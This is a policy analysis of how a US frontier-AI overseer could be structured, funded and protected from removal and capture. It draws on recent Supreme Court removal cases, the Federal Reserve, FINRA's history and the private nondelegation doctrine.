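In March 2025, President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's two remaining Democrats. He accused them of no misconduct and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC plainly uses executive power, since it issues binding rules, enforces them through its own hearings and sues companies. The majority overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Dozens of other boards and commissions have similar for-cause removal protections, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* says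 these are now on "precarious legal footing."

A commission that could write binding tests for frontier models, fine Google or hold back a release would have the same kinds of power as the FTC. Congress could still write "for cause" into the statute, but a court would probably strike out those words and leave everything else in force. Presidents now control broad powers that Congress gave to agencies because it believed presidents could not control them, a result that worried Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority. Anyone drafting an AI law should therefore ask which powers they would want the overseer to have under a president they distrust.

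Congress could add a clause that cancels the overseer's strongest powers if a court strikes down its protection against removal. But that would give a developer that disliked the overseer a strong reason to sue.

### The attacks on Powell and Cook

Trump wanted the Federal Reserve, chaired by Jerome Powell, to set much lower interest rates. In April 2025 he wrote that Powell's termination could not come fast enough. When he attacked Powell again on April 21, the S&P 500 stock index fell by 2.4%, although investors were also worried about tariffs. The next day Trump said he had no intention of firing Powell.

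In January 2026 Powell disclosed that the Justice Department had sent the Fed grand jury subpoenas about his testimony to Congress on a building renovation. He called the inquiry a pretext for pressure over interest rates. This time stocks barely moved, though gold hit a record price. Investors may have doubted that the threat would succeed or become used to such threats. Either way, the Fed could not count on a market panic to protect it.

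An AI overseer could count even less on investors to object if it were fired. Many would be pleased to see a strict AI regulator fired, because the companies they own might then release products sooner.

The Senate was a more useful ally because Trump needed it to confirm Powell's successor. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican on the banking committee, said in January that he would oppose every Fed nominee until the Justice Department's case was resolved. Republicans held that committee by 13 to 11, so his vote against a nominee could produce a tie. But the Senate had gone along with Trump in September 2025, when it confirmed Stephen Miran, a White House economic adviser, to the Fed's board by 48 to 47. Miran joined the board while on unpaid leave from his White House job.

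Powell stayed until his term as chair ended, and Trump's nominee, Kevin Warsh, took over in May 2026. The fixed term made Trump wait about sixteen months to install his own chair. At an AI overseer, a similar delay could span several generations of models, but it would only postpone the change in leadership.

In August 2025, Trump became the first president in the Fed's 111-year history to try to fire one of its governors, Lisa Cook, whose term runs until 2038. According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), on August 20 a federal housing official, William Pulte, posted a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. Less than 30 minutes later, Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!" Five days after the accusation, he announced that he had fired her.

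Cook was accused of taking out mortgages on homes in Michigan and Georgia two weeks apart in 2021, before she joined the Fed, and promising to make each one her main residence. Such a promise can lower the interest rate. Cook has denied committing fraud.

Five justices rejected the government's argument that courts can't review what a president calls "cause". They also held that the cause must be substantial, and that judges should consider how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to the official's work. Otherwise a president could use any mistake to get a "more congenial" replacement. But the Supreme Court decided the case on the narrower point that Trump had not given Cook an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. It did not decide whether the alleged fraud would justify firing her. As Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception*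 (2026) points out, presidents can still fire governors if they establish cause more carefully.

Trump soon tried again, setting up a committee on October 9 to investigate Cook and ordering a White House hearing for November 5, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort* (2026). President William Howard Taft had also convened a committee of inquiry before he dismissed two officials. The administration later moved Cook's hearing to December 14, as Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) reports.

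Cook has declined to appear. Her lawyers called the process unfair and committed to a predetermined outcome, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes* quotes one of them as saying she has "no legal obligation" to attend. Refusing is risky because the ruling entitled her only to a chance to respond, and the administration may argue that she turned one down. If Trump fires her again, judges will probably have to decide what counts as cause.

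Who holds a post during a lawsuit can matter more than the final judgment. A court order kept Cook in office, and in early December she was still a governor, more than 15 months after Trump announced her dismissal. Slaughter won in the trial court, but the Supreme Court suspended that ruling, so she was out of office when she finally lost. Humphrey's estate won only money. This is especially true in AI, where a replacement could approve several dangerous models before a court ruled.

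### Could an AI overseer claim the Fed's exception?

The Fed's special treatment began with one sentence in the Supreme Court's unsigned *Wilcox* order of May 2025. Two fired board members had argued that if Trump could remove them, he could remove the Fed's governors too. The Court disagreed, calling the Fed a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" and describing it as an heir to the two national banks that Congress had chartered in 1791 and 1816. Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025) reports that Justice Elena Kagan called the order a "puzzle" in her dissent, because the Fed's independence rests on the same legal foundations as other agencies'.

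The designer of an AI overseer could copy part of that description by giving it private members, regional offices and an unusual structure. But "quasi-private" is an odd reason to protect Cook, since she sits on the public board in Washington, and the privately owned part of the Fed is its regional Reserve Banks. The history is no better a reason, because the president could remove the Second Bank's public directors at will, though not the directors elected by shareholders.

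In *Cook*, the majority relied more on the Fed's work than on its structure. Roberts wrote that the founders saw the danger of political control over money and therefore kept both Banks independent of the president. The key point for the majority was that the Fed continued this principle, even though it was much more powerful than the Banks. Justice Clarence Thomas answered in dissent that the Banks had no government power at all. They did not officially set monetary policy or regulate other banks, whereas the Fed's board can fine a bank $1 million a day.

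Thomas better describes the Banks' legal powers, and Roberts better describes their influence over state banks, but neither account helps an AI overseer. The closest early example of federal safety regulation may be an 1838 law under which judges appointed inspectors to examine steamboat boilers. Those inspectors did not set monetary policy, and the law came almost half a century after the founding debates.

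Congress could not easily solve the problem by having the Fed oversee AI. The Supreme Court warned in a footnote that its ruling does not cover new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy," and testing whether an AI model can help someone make a virus is far removed from monetary policy.

The Fed's exception has narrower support than the vote suggests. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined both majority opinions. The other three justices who protected Cook would have protected Slaughter too. Thomas would let presidents fire Fed governors at will. Justices Samuel Alito, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett thought the Court should not have settled the constitutional question, which the government had chosen not to raise but a later president might.

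Barrett also asked whether history might support exceptions for other institutions and complained that the majority had not answered. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, asked why Congress could shield monetary policy from political interference but not other sensitive work. Lawyers for an AI overseer would certainly repeat her question. They would need to persuade at least two justices who have just rejected her view, so Congress should not design the overseer assuming they will succeed.

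### The case for letting presidents fire regulators

One argument for presidential control, which Roberts makes in *Slaughter*, is that it lets voters hold someone responsible for officials' decisions. If an AI overseer approves a model that causes a disaster, voters can't remove its commissioners, but they can vote against the president who kept them. Roberts adds that protecting officials from the president doesn't remove politics from their work, and often makes them more dependent on Congress. The Fed's history supports him on that point, since its leaders have repeatedly adjusted their plans to avoid trouble with Congress.

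Humphrey's career is another reason to doubt that protected officials will be neutral experts. Gorsuch recounts that Humphrey was a Republican politician with close ties to lumber companies that an FTC investigation had hurt. Humphrey had called the FTC "an instrument of oppression" and its publicity socialist propaganda. Removal protection can keep captured officials in office as well as honest ones. If a president gave a similar friend of the AI laboratories a protected seven-year term, the next president would have to leave that person in place.

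Dan Katz and Stephen Miran proposed a more balanced form of presidential control in a 2024 paper for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative research group. The president could fire Fed governors at will, and their terms would shrink from fourteen years to eight. In return, the regional Reserve Banks would gain power. State governors would choose the banks' boards, and all twelve Reserve Bank presidents would vote at every meeting on interest rates. Fed governors could not work for the executive branch for four years after leaving.

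The seven Fed governors now hold seven of the twelve votes on interest rates, so a president who controlled them all would control the result. Under the plan they would hold seven of nineteen, or about 37%, and a president who replaced every governor would still need three Reserve Bank presidents to win a vote. But the plan also depends on politicians respecting the line between the Fed and the White House, and Miran's own appointment is not encouraging. The proposed ban on leaving the Fed for a White House job would not have stopped him, but his leave of absence created the same doubt about whom he served.

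This balance would be hard to copy for AI. If members chosen by state governors could help block a release, they would be using federal power without a federal appointment, which the Constitution probably forbids. They could advise or publish a dissent without raising that problem.

The strongest reason to insulate the Fed from politicians is that they are tempted to cut interest rates before an election and leave the inflation for later. A president could be similarly tempted to approve an AI model, because its maker's customers and shareholders gain at once, and an accident might happen under another president. A president could also hold back a model to punish a company that had criticized the White House.

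But insulation has a track record in monetary policy, while nobody has tried it in AI. The Fed's officials also share a fairly settled goal of stable prices and high employment. People disagree much more about how much danger from a frontier model is acceptable in return for its benefits. An examiner is well placed to measure the danger, but has no special right to decide how much the country should accept. Elected officials should decide that, provided they can't change or hide the test results.

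### Choosing a design

*Slaughter* leaves some room for this division. The Supreme Court distinguished enforcing the law from work that is only "investigative and informative", and said Congress could create independent agencies to help with its own functions. A testing office that reported to Congress would therefore have a better claim to protection from removal than a commission that issued orders.

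| Design | Who can remove its leaders | Strongest power it could probably have | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission with fixed terms | The president, at will | Blocking a release | The president can replace its members or leave it unable to act |
| Unit inside a department | The president or department head | Blocking a release, through the department | The department can quietly reassign its staff |
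| Private nonprofit with a self-renewing board | Its own board | Testing and certifying, with a public agency approving binding rules | Outsiders may have no way to correct it |
| Testing office that reports to Congress | Congress, for stated causes | Investigating and publishing | It can't stop a release |

A commission would still have some advantages over a single director. If members' terms ended in different years, a president who let members finish their terms would inherit several chosen by someone else. A president who fired them would need the Senate to confirm permanent replacements, and the fired members could explain publicly what they had been working on. Members' written dissents could also reveal that a majority had ignored a bad test result.

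A president can stop a commission from working by firing members and not replacing them. When Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board had only two members left. It needed three to decide cases, so it could not decide any for most of the year. To prevent a president from halting AI testing this way, a statute should let the remaining members act, and let senior staff continue routine tests if no members remain. But letting the remaining members act would also let a president control the commission by keeping one loyal member and leaving the other seats empty, so a lone member should not be able to approve a model that the staff had found dangerous.

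A unit inside a department would be the quickest to set up and the easiest to hold responsible. The department's secretary would answer to Congress for the unit's decisions and could defend it inside the administration. But a president who wanted a different decision could dismiss the secretary, as Jackson dismissed William Duane. The current White House task force has even less protection, since its leader, Jay Clayton, is a presidential appointee and no statute requires the task force to exist.

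Congress may be able to protect a lower-ranking officer from dismissal. In 1886 the Supreme Court allowed it to limit the removal of such officers when a department head had appointed them. The secretary could therefore appoint a chief examiner whom the law would allow to be fired only for stated causes. Since the president could fire the secretary at will, this would create only one layer of protection, whereas the Court rejected two layers in *Free Enterprise Fund*.

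The chief examiner would run tests and publish results but would have no power to approve or block a model. This limited role would make the examiner's protection from being fired easier to defend, but the protection might still not survive. Sotomayor warned that the reasoning in *Slaughter* could apply to lower-ranking officers and even ordinary civil servants, and the majority did not rule this out.

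A private nonprofit would give the president the least power over its leaders. Its board could be self-renewing, with members choosing their own successors, as many universities' trustees do. Such boards can be very durable. In 1819 the Supreme Court stopped New Hampshire from taking over Dartmouth College by changing the membership of its board. That ruling limited the states, so it would not stop Congress from withdrawing an AI body's official role, but the body could keep testing any models that companies let it examine.

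The same independence would make it an easy target for populists. If the laboratories chose the first members, those members could pick like-minded successors, and no election would change the board. The founding document could reduce this danger by letting universities, state attorneys general and organizations that use AI nominate most of the first board, and by limiting every member to one term. It should not let the president or a federal agency appoint a majority, because courts could then treat the nonprofit as part of the government and its directors as removable officials.

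*Slaughter* probably lets presidents fire SEC commissioners too, which would make it easier for an administration to stall a private nonprofit's rules at the agency that supervises it. The law could limit this by requiring the agency to accept or reject each rule within 90 days and give its reasons. If the agency missed the deadline, the nonprofit could publish the rule as a voluntary standard, but [constitutional limits on private power](#) would keep the nonprofit from enforcing it alone.

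The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is a working example of an office that reports to Congress. Congress can remove its head only by impeachment or by a joint resolution, which requires a hearing and one of five listed causes. An AI testing office under GAO, or one built like it, could tell the public that a model had failed even if the White House wanted the model released. But it could not also have the power to block the release. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a law that gave GAO's head power over federal budget cuts, ruling that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

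Congress could connect the two jobs by requiring the president's appointee to respond publicly to each finding. If the testing office reported that a model could help people make a deadly virus, the appointee would have to block the release or sign a statement, with any dangerous details removed, explaining why it should go ahead. A president could replace an appointee who refused to sign, as Trump replaced officials who stood in his way. But the test result would remain on the record, and the new appointee would have to sign the same statement.

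A testing office's power to demand access to an unreleased model is less clear. Congress can order companies to provide information for its investigations, but a permanent requirement to submit every frontier model looks more like law enforcement. The safer arrangement would put the duty to submit models in the statute and let the Justice Department enforce it. A hostile administration could then refuse to sue a company that withheld its model, though the testing office could still publish the company's name.

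## Industry self-regulation, capture and the limits on private power

A private nonprofit would be the hardest kind of AI overseer for a president to control, but it could not force a developer to do anything unless the government delegated some power to it. FINRA, the largest working example of that arrangement, is a private corporation that can fine a brokerage firm or put it out of business. Dealers captured FINRA's predecessor in the 1990s, and firms that FINRA has punished are now asking courts to decide how much power a private body may hold.

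### How FINRA works

Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered national securities association. FINRA is the only one, as Shumaker's *FINRA Under Fire* (2026) notes, so a firm it expels has no other association to join. FINRA has more than 3,200 member firms.

FINRA's staff draft its rules, often with advice from committees of industry members, and its board votes on them. FINRA then sends each rule to the SEC, which publishes it for comment and approves or rejects it. Some routine changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.

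FINRA examiners visit every member firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. Firms must hand over records and answer questions, and FINRA can expel a firm that refuses. Firms usually settle when examiners find a violation. If a firm fights the charge, a FINRA hearing officer decides the case with two panelists, who usually come from the industry.

FINRA's hearings have much of the formality of a court. In *OHO Order 26-13* (2026), a defendant asked a hearing officer to dismiss his case. FINRA's code has no procedure for this, so the officer treated the request as a motion to decide the case without a hearing. The defendant had not supplied the required sworn statements and had missed the deadline by almost six weeks.

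A firm that loses a FINRA case can appeal to a council inside FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court. An AI developer that used every stage of a similar process could release several new models before the final ruling.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas. Public governors can't have a material business relationship with a member firm. InvestmentNews' *SEC, FINRA partnership necessary to 'keep a pulse on the market'* reports that Robert Cook, FINRA's chief executive, has called for a regulatory structure with "more industry voice". People who worry about capture would say the industry's ten seats are already enough.

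### From a voluntary club to a supervised regulator

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", a passage that the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, quotes in a commentary on AI. In 1938 the Maloney Act extended this approach to dealers who traded outside the exchanges, and in 1939 they formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD).

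Dealers did not have to join the NASD, but the law let members sell securities to one another at a discount while charging outsiders the same price as the public, so a dealer who stayed out found it hard to compete. A voluntary AI body would need a similar incentive to join. Thomas suggests that federal agencies could buy AI only from developers that follow the body's standards, but this would put little pressure on a company with few government customers.

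Congress expanded the SEC's power in 1975, after self-regulation had repeatedly fallen short. More of the rules and disciplinary decisions made by the industry's own regulatory bodies then needed the SEC's approval or review, and the SEC could rewrite their rules. In 1983 Congress made membership in these bodies generally compulsory. The Cato Institute calls this the "federalization" of self-regulation, and accepts that some of it was justified because a private body was deciding who could stay in business. An AI overseer that began with light supervision would probably follow the same course after its first serious failure.

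### How dealers captured the NASD

The NASD also owned and regulated Nasdaq, an electronic stock market. Dealers there bought stocks at one quoted price, sold them at a higher one, and kept the difference, called the spread. They quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that for 70 of the 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks they examined, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth, such as $20⅛.

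Avoiding odd eighths kept the spread at a quarter of a dollar or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes lost at least $250 to the dealers, compared with $125 at a spread of one-eighth. Newspapers reported the findings in May 1994. Dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen started using odd eighths almost immediately, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half, a sudden change that is hard to explain innocently.

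The Justice Department sued 24 large dealers in July 1996 and settled with them. In August the SEC reported that dealers had followed a shared pricing convention and that some had harassed colleagues who undercut it. It found that the NASD had known about the convention since at least 1990 but had not properly investigated, and had been slow to punish dealers who refused to honor their quotes or reported trades late. The SEC blamed the dealers' excessive influence over the NASD.

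But the NASD was not lenient with everyone. Some small firms and day traders used Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders to profit from dealers who were slow to update their prices. The dealers hated this, and the SEC found that the NASD had put a disproportionate share of its enforcement effort into stopping the practice. A captured AI body could likewise approve its founders' models quickly and keep a rival's cheaper model in testing for months.

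The NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on policing the market. People from outside the industry had to hold at least half the seats on its board. Professional hearing officers took charge of disciplinary cases that panels of dealers had run. The NASD had already moved regulation into a separate subsidiary, and it later sold Nasdaq. In 2007 it merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to become FINRA.

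These changes removed the most obvious conflict of interest but did not end the suspicion. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and whistleblowers have complained of capture, and that a former enforcement chief has criticized FINRA's fines as too low.

The SEC had held its expanded powers since 1975, but two professors, not the agency, uncovered the pricing convention. They could do so because dealers' quotes were public and anyone with a computer could search them for a pattern. AI safety tests leave no such public record unless a law requires one.

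### What courts require of a private regulator

The private nondelegation doctrine is the constitutional limit on giving government power to private parties without public supervision. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces it to two coal cases. One of them, *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), concerned a 1935 law that let the largest coal producers negotiate wages and hours with miners and then imposed the terms on smaller producers. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it let businesses regulate their competitors.

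Congress tried again with a law that let boards of producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's authority.

The Court applied the same test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that makes service affordable across the country. A private nonprofit estimates how much the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set the payments. Challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the nonprofit's figures. The Court answered that even routine approval is enough, so long as the figures have no effect without the agency's "say-so."

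That ruling makes private rule-writing fairly safe, but it settles much less about private enforcement. The main test case on enforcement involves Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm that FINRA tried to expel through a fast-track process. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the case, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because an expelled firm has to close its securities business, and a later victory at the SEC can't bring it back.

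Alpine wanted a much broader ruling, but the Supreme Court declined to hear its case in June 2025. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) suggests that the justices may have thought an early-stage dispute was the wrong case for such a large question. FINRA then changed its rules, and in April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of Alpine's lawsuit and held that FINRA is a private entity, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. She ruled for FINRA on seven of eight counts. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that the last, a claim that firms facing FINRA penalties have a right to a jury, must go directly to an appeals court.

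Alpine filed its suit in October 2022, so even this partial answer took three and a half years. Other brokers are still suing. A laboratory with billions of dollars at stake could afford a longer lawsuit than Alpine's.

Courts are in direct conflict over private regulation of horse racing. In 2020 Congress let a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety under FTC oversight. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down in November 2022 because the FTC could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power the next month. The Fifth Circuit now accepts the rulemaking but not the enforcement. It repeated that position in June 2026, after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research* (Thornton 2026, *For Second Time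 in Two Years, Fifth Circuit Rules HISA Enforcement Provisions Are Unconstitutional*).

The Fifth Circuit objected that the authority can open investigations, impose fines and sue people without asking the FTC. The FTC can reverse a penalty later, but the penalty usually takes effect at once, and an accused trainer may settle before any official looks at the case. The Sixth Circuit disagreed in December 2025. It thought later review was enough, partly because the FTC could issue a rule requiring the authority to get permission before acting.

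The Sixth Circuit's position fits better with *Consumers' Research*, where the FCC's power to refuse mattered more than how often the FCC used that power. But the Fifth Circuit has a fair point about timing, because an investigation can hurt someone long before an agency reviews it, whereas a telephone company owes nothing until the FCC sets its payment. By September 2026, people on both sides and the federal government had asked the Supreme Court to intervene.

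| Power of a private AI body | Supervision that would probably satisfy courts | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing voluntary standards and test results | None | Antitrust law still applies |
| Writing binding rules | A federal agency approves each rule and can change it | Whether an agency's silence counts as approval |
| Investigating and fining developers | Agency review of penalties | The Fifth Circuit also wants agency control over investigations and charges |
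| Expelling a developer or blocking a release | Agency review of the merits before the decision takes effect | The *Alpine* ruling was preliminary and concerned a brokerage firm |

Congress should write an AI law that would satisfy the strictest of these courts, because SpaceX, which now includes xAI, is headquartered in Texas, where the Fifth Circuit's ruling is binding.

### Supervision exposes the body to presidents

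Courts can treat a private body as part of the government if the government has too much control over it. The Congressional Research Service explains that some courts ask whether Congress created a corporation for government purposes and kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The Supreme Court twice treated Amtrak, the passenger railroad, as part of the government, although Congress had declared by law that it was not. A similar ruling on an AI overseer would expose its directors to dismissal.

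The tests are in some tension. In *Consumers' Research*, the FCC's power to appoint the nonprofit's board helped to show that it was properly supervised. In the Amtrak cases, a similar power helped to show that the railroad was governmental. The horseracing authority now also faces the argument that it is governmental. A petition from Gulf Coast Racing, listed by Supreme Court Report, argues that Congress had to follow the constitutional rules for appointing officials, even though the authority's founders had incorporated it as a private nonprofit.

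An AI law could reduce this risk by giving the supervising agency power over the overseer's decisions and letting others choose the overseer's directors. Thomas relies on the private board for independence. Only the board could remove its members, whose staggered terms would last more than four years. But a president who controlled the agency could have it reject every rule the board passed.

*Consumers' Research* makes this problem worse in one respect. An agency may approve private work as freely as it likes, so a friendly administration can leave the experts alone, but a hostile one can use the same power to stop them. The agency could also rewrite the rules. Thomas would limit its edits to subjects listed in the statute, require it to give reasons and let courts settle disputes. Those are good protections against a bad rewrite, but the models concerned could be obsolete before a lawsuit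 ended.

If the SEC misses its final deadline for deciding on a proposed FINRA rule, securities law treats the rule as approved. Congress could copy this provision for AI so that an administration could not stop a rule by ignoring it. A court might decide that silence is not the "say-so" the Constitution requires, but someone would at least have to sue to block the rule.

Regulated companies can also use the government supervisor against their regulator. Tupikova (2026), in *Churchill Downs Asks the FTC to Investigate Horse Racing's Own Regulator*, reports that Churchill Downs, which owns the Kentucky Derby, asked the FTC in September 2026 to review the horseracing authority's governance, transparency and technology controls. The complaint may be justified, and members should have somewhere to take complaints. But the president had gained the power to fire the FTC's commissioners only two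 months earlier. An AI laboratory with friends in the White House could make the same kind of request whenever a test went badly.

The private body is safest doing work that needs no agency's approval. Like a testing office under Congress, it could test models and publish the results, and let a public agency issue any orders.

### A regulator with only a few members

Peer discipline is workable at FINRA because, with 3,200 members, it can usually find panelists who have no particular reason to help or hurt the firm in front of them. An AI body might start with only a few members, and all of them would have a stake in each case. Google, for instance, competes with Anthropic but also owns part of it and sells it computing power, so a Google executive judging an Anthropic model would have reasons to be either too harsh or too lenient.

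Thomas sees an advantage here because each rule costs some developers more than others, so at least one company should always want the body to enforce it. This is plausible for a single rule, but the same few companies would judge one another year after year. OpenAI could go easy on Google and expect the favor back later. The Nasdaq dealers were also rivals, but they kept to a convention that made them all richer, and AI developers should find this easier because there are far fewer of them.

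Expulsion would also be a much weaker threat. If FINRA expels a small brokerage firm, customers can move their accounts to thousands of others. If an AI body stopped OpenAI from releasing models, businesses across the country would complain to Congress, and the body would know this before it voted. It would need smaller penalties that it could realistically impose, such as the extra testing and stricter monitoring that Thomas suggests. Member companies should have no vote on these penalties.

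Staffing is difficult for a related reason. Most people who can test a frontier model have worked at one of a few laboratories, may still own shares in it and may want to go back. FINRA, by contrast, can hire from thousands of firms and from the many lawyers and accountants who know the securities business. Thomas proposes that full-time staff run the tests and that engineers on loan from the companies help draft rules. The loans would still need care, because an engineer from Meta could learn how a rival's unreleased model works.

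Thomas has a more original idea for people who stay at the laboratories. Each developer would name safety officers, who would sit together on a standing committee and could warn the body's board directly. Those who approved safety tests might need a license from the body. An engineer who refused to sign off on a dangerous model could then cite a professional duty and would hold a credential that other employers recognized. But a license is most useful where there are many possible employers, and frontier AI has few.

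A small membership also raises the antitrust risk. Three companies that control much of a market can do more damage by colluding than three brokerage firms can. Thomas wants Congress to exempt safety coordination from antitrust law. He suggests that, until then, the president use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets companies cooperate under government sponsorship, to set up a voluntary body. An exemption should cover test methods and incident reports but not prices, pay or release dates. The Justice Department was able to sue the Nasdaq dealers because no law protected their pricing convention, and it should keep the power to sue AI companies over similar agreements.

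### The argument over a FINRA for AI

Support for the idea grew quickly in the summer of 2026. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all praised Demis Hassabis's plan. Voters who distrust the industry might well see agreement among such bitter rivals as a bad sign.

The best argument for a compulsory body is that, as *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model* points out, a company that spends more on safety releases its models later and loses customers to competitors. The laboratories already have a voluntary group, the Frontier Model Forum, but as Lawfare noted in April, it has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. This doesn't prove that the regulator should be private, since a federal agency could also bind every company.

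Thomas answers that Congress could in theory let an agency pay engineers $1 million a year, collect fees from industry and skip the usual procedures, but that it has never combined all three in one agency. He is mostly right. Federal bank regulators collect fees and pay more than ordinary agencies, but nowhere near $1 million. The case for a private body is therefore strongest for hiring testers and much weaker for punishing companies, which requires lawyers more than machine-learning engineers.

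The Cato Institute proposes a similar division of work. It thinks a single private body with the power to write standards, investigate companies, judge them and block their models would attract so much federal supervision that it would lose the speed that justified creating it. It instead proposes several "mini-FINRAs", each testing for one kind of danger under an agency that knows the subject. One for cyberattacks would answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological threats to the health department. A federal agency would either issue any order to stop a release itself or review the order before it took effect.

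This would solve much of the constitutional problem, and a president would have to interfere with several bodies to stop all the testing. But no existing agency specializes in some of the dangers, such as AI systems that escape human control, which the Cato Institute itself lists among the risks. The institute would leave a few hard questions to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models, and loss of control would have to be one of them. The plan also lets developers seek the most lenient examiner, as its supporters admit.

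Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy makes the conservative case in the Washington Examiner, with the slogan "delegate expertise, not sovereignty." He likes the idea of a private body because it can hire at market rates, update its tests quickly and run without taxpayers' money. Under his proposal, the body could test models and recommend action, but a federal supervisor would approve binding rules and review serious penalties before they took effect. Members would not decide which companies the rules covered.

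Hoefer also wants any compulsory body to expire after five years unless Congress renews it. This might reassure conservatives who fear a permanent bureaucracy, but the body would have an even shorter life than the First Bank and would face its first renewal fight before it had much of a record.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, objects to the idea on constitutional grounds. If the overseer's powers are in doubt from the first day, a developer can sue as soon as it gets a bad result, and the body may spend its early years in court. Hoefer's version is less exposed to this challenge because its private experts would only make recommendations.

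Critics on the left worry more about who benefits. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026), former Treasury official Graham Steele accepts that a self-regulatory organization could be one part of AI regulation but never the whole of it. He fears a system that locks in a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense. The day after his article appeared, The Information reported that the three leading laboratories would go ahead without government oversight.

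Wilkins (2026), his colleague at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive research group, goes further. *Fear Itself* rejects industry self-regulation and calls for democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society. At Brookings, Tom Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* focuses on ensuring that laboratories' decisions serve the public interest. Wheeler led the FCC from 2013 to 2017, so he has experience supervising the private body that the Supreme Court later considered in *Consumers' Research*.

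Thomas's supporters can reply that his design is not self-regulation in the sense these critics reject, since a federal agency would approve every rule and could enforce the rules itself. They can also point out that public regulators fail. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had been chairman of Nasdaq, and his industry looks like it trusted an insider too much. The SEC also missed the fraud, although it had received detailed complaints about him since 1992.

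This reply works better against Wheeler's title than against Wilkins. Thomas would let civil society help choose the first independent governors, but he reserves no seats for workers or consumers. Public trust matters abroad as well. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, three technology policy researchers, discussed on Lawfare's podcast whether allied countries would accept standards from an industry-funded American body.

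The method for choosing later governors is the weakest part of Thomas's plan. A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the sitting independent governors and a majority of the industry governors. Thomas wants people whom the industry respects, but this rule would let the industry veto anyone it found too critical. On a board like FINRA's, with 12 independent governors and 10 from the industry, the industry governors could gain a 10 to 9 majority by blocking replacements for three departing independents.

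The statute could prevent this by letting departing governors stay until their successors take office and by giving the industry no vote on independent seats. Companies would still have their own governors to explain what a rule would cost them, but they would lose the power to choose their critics, which the Nasdaq dealers had used effectively.

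## Who pays, and who can cut off the money

Companies may fund an overseer even if they can't choose its governors, and anyone who pays can threaten to stop. If the money passes through the government, a president or Congress can also threaten to withhold it. Since early 2025, opponents have attacked a consumer finance agency, an audit regulator, public broadcasting and a peace institute through their funding or property. They did serious damage without repealing any of the underlying laws.

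### Four sources of money

An overseer could live on yearly appropriations from Congress, fees from the firms it oversees, its own earnings or the income from an endowment.

| Source | Example | Who can stop the money |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriations | SEC | Either chamber of Congress, by not passing a spending bill; the president, by veto |
| Fees on the overseen | FINRA | Firms that are free to leave; any agency that must approve the fees; Congress, by law |
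| Own earnings | Federal Reserve | Congress, by law |
| Endowment | Private universities | Whoever controls the board |

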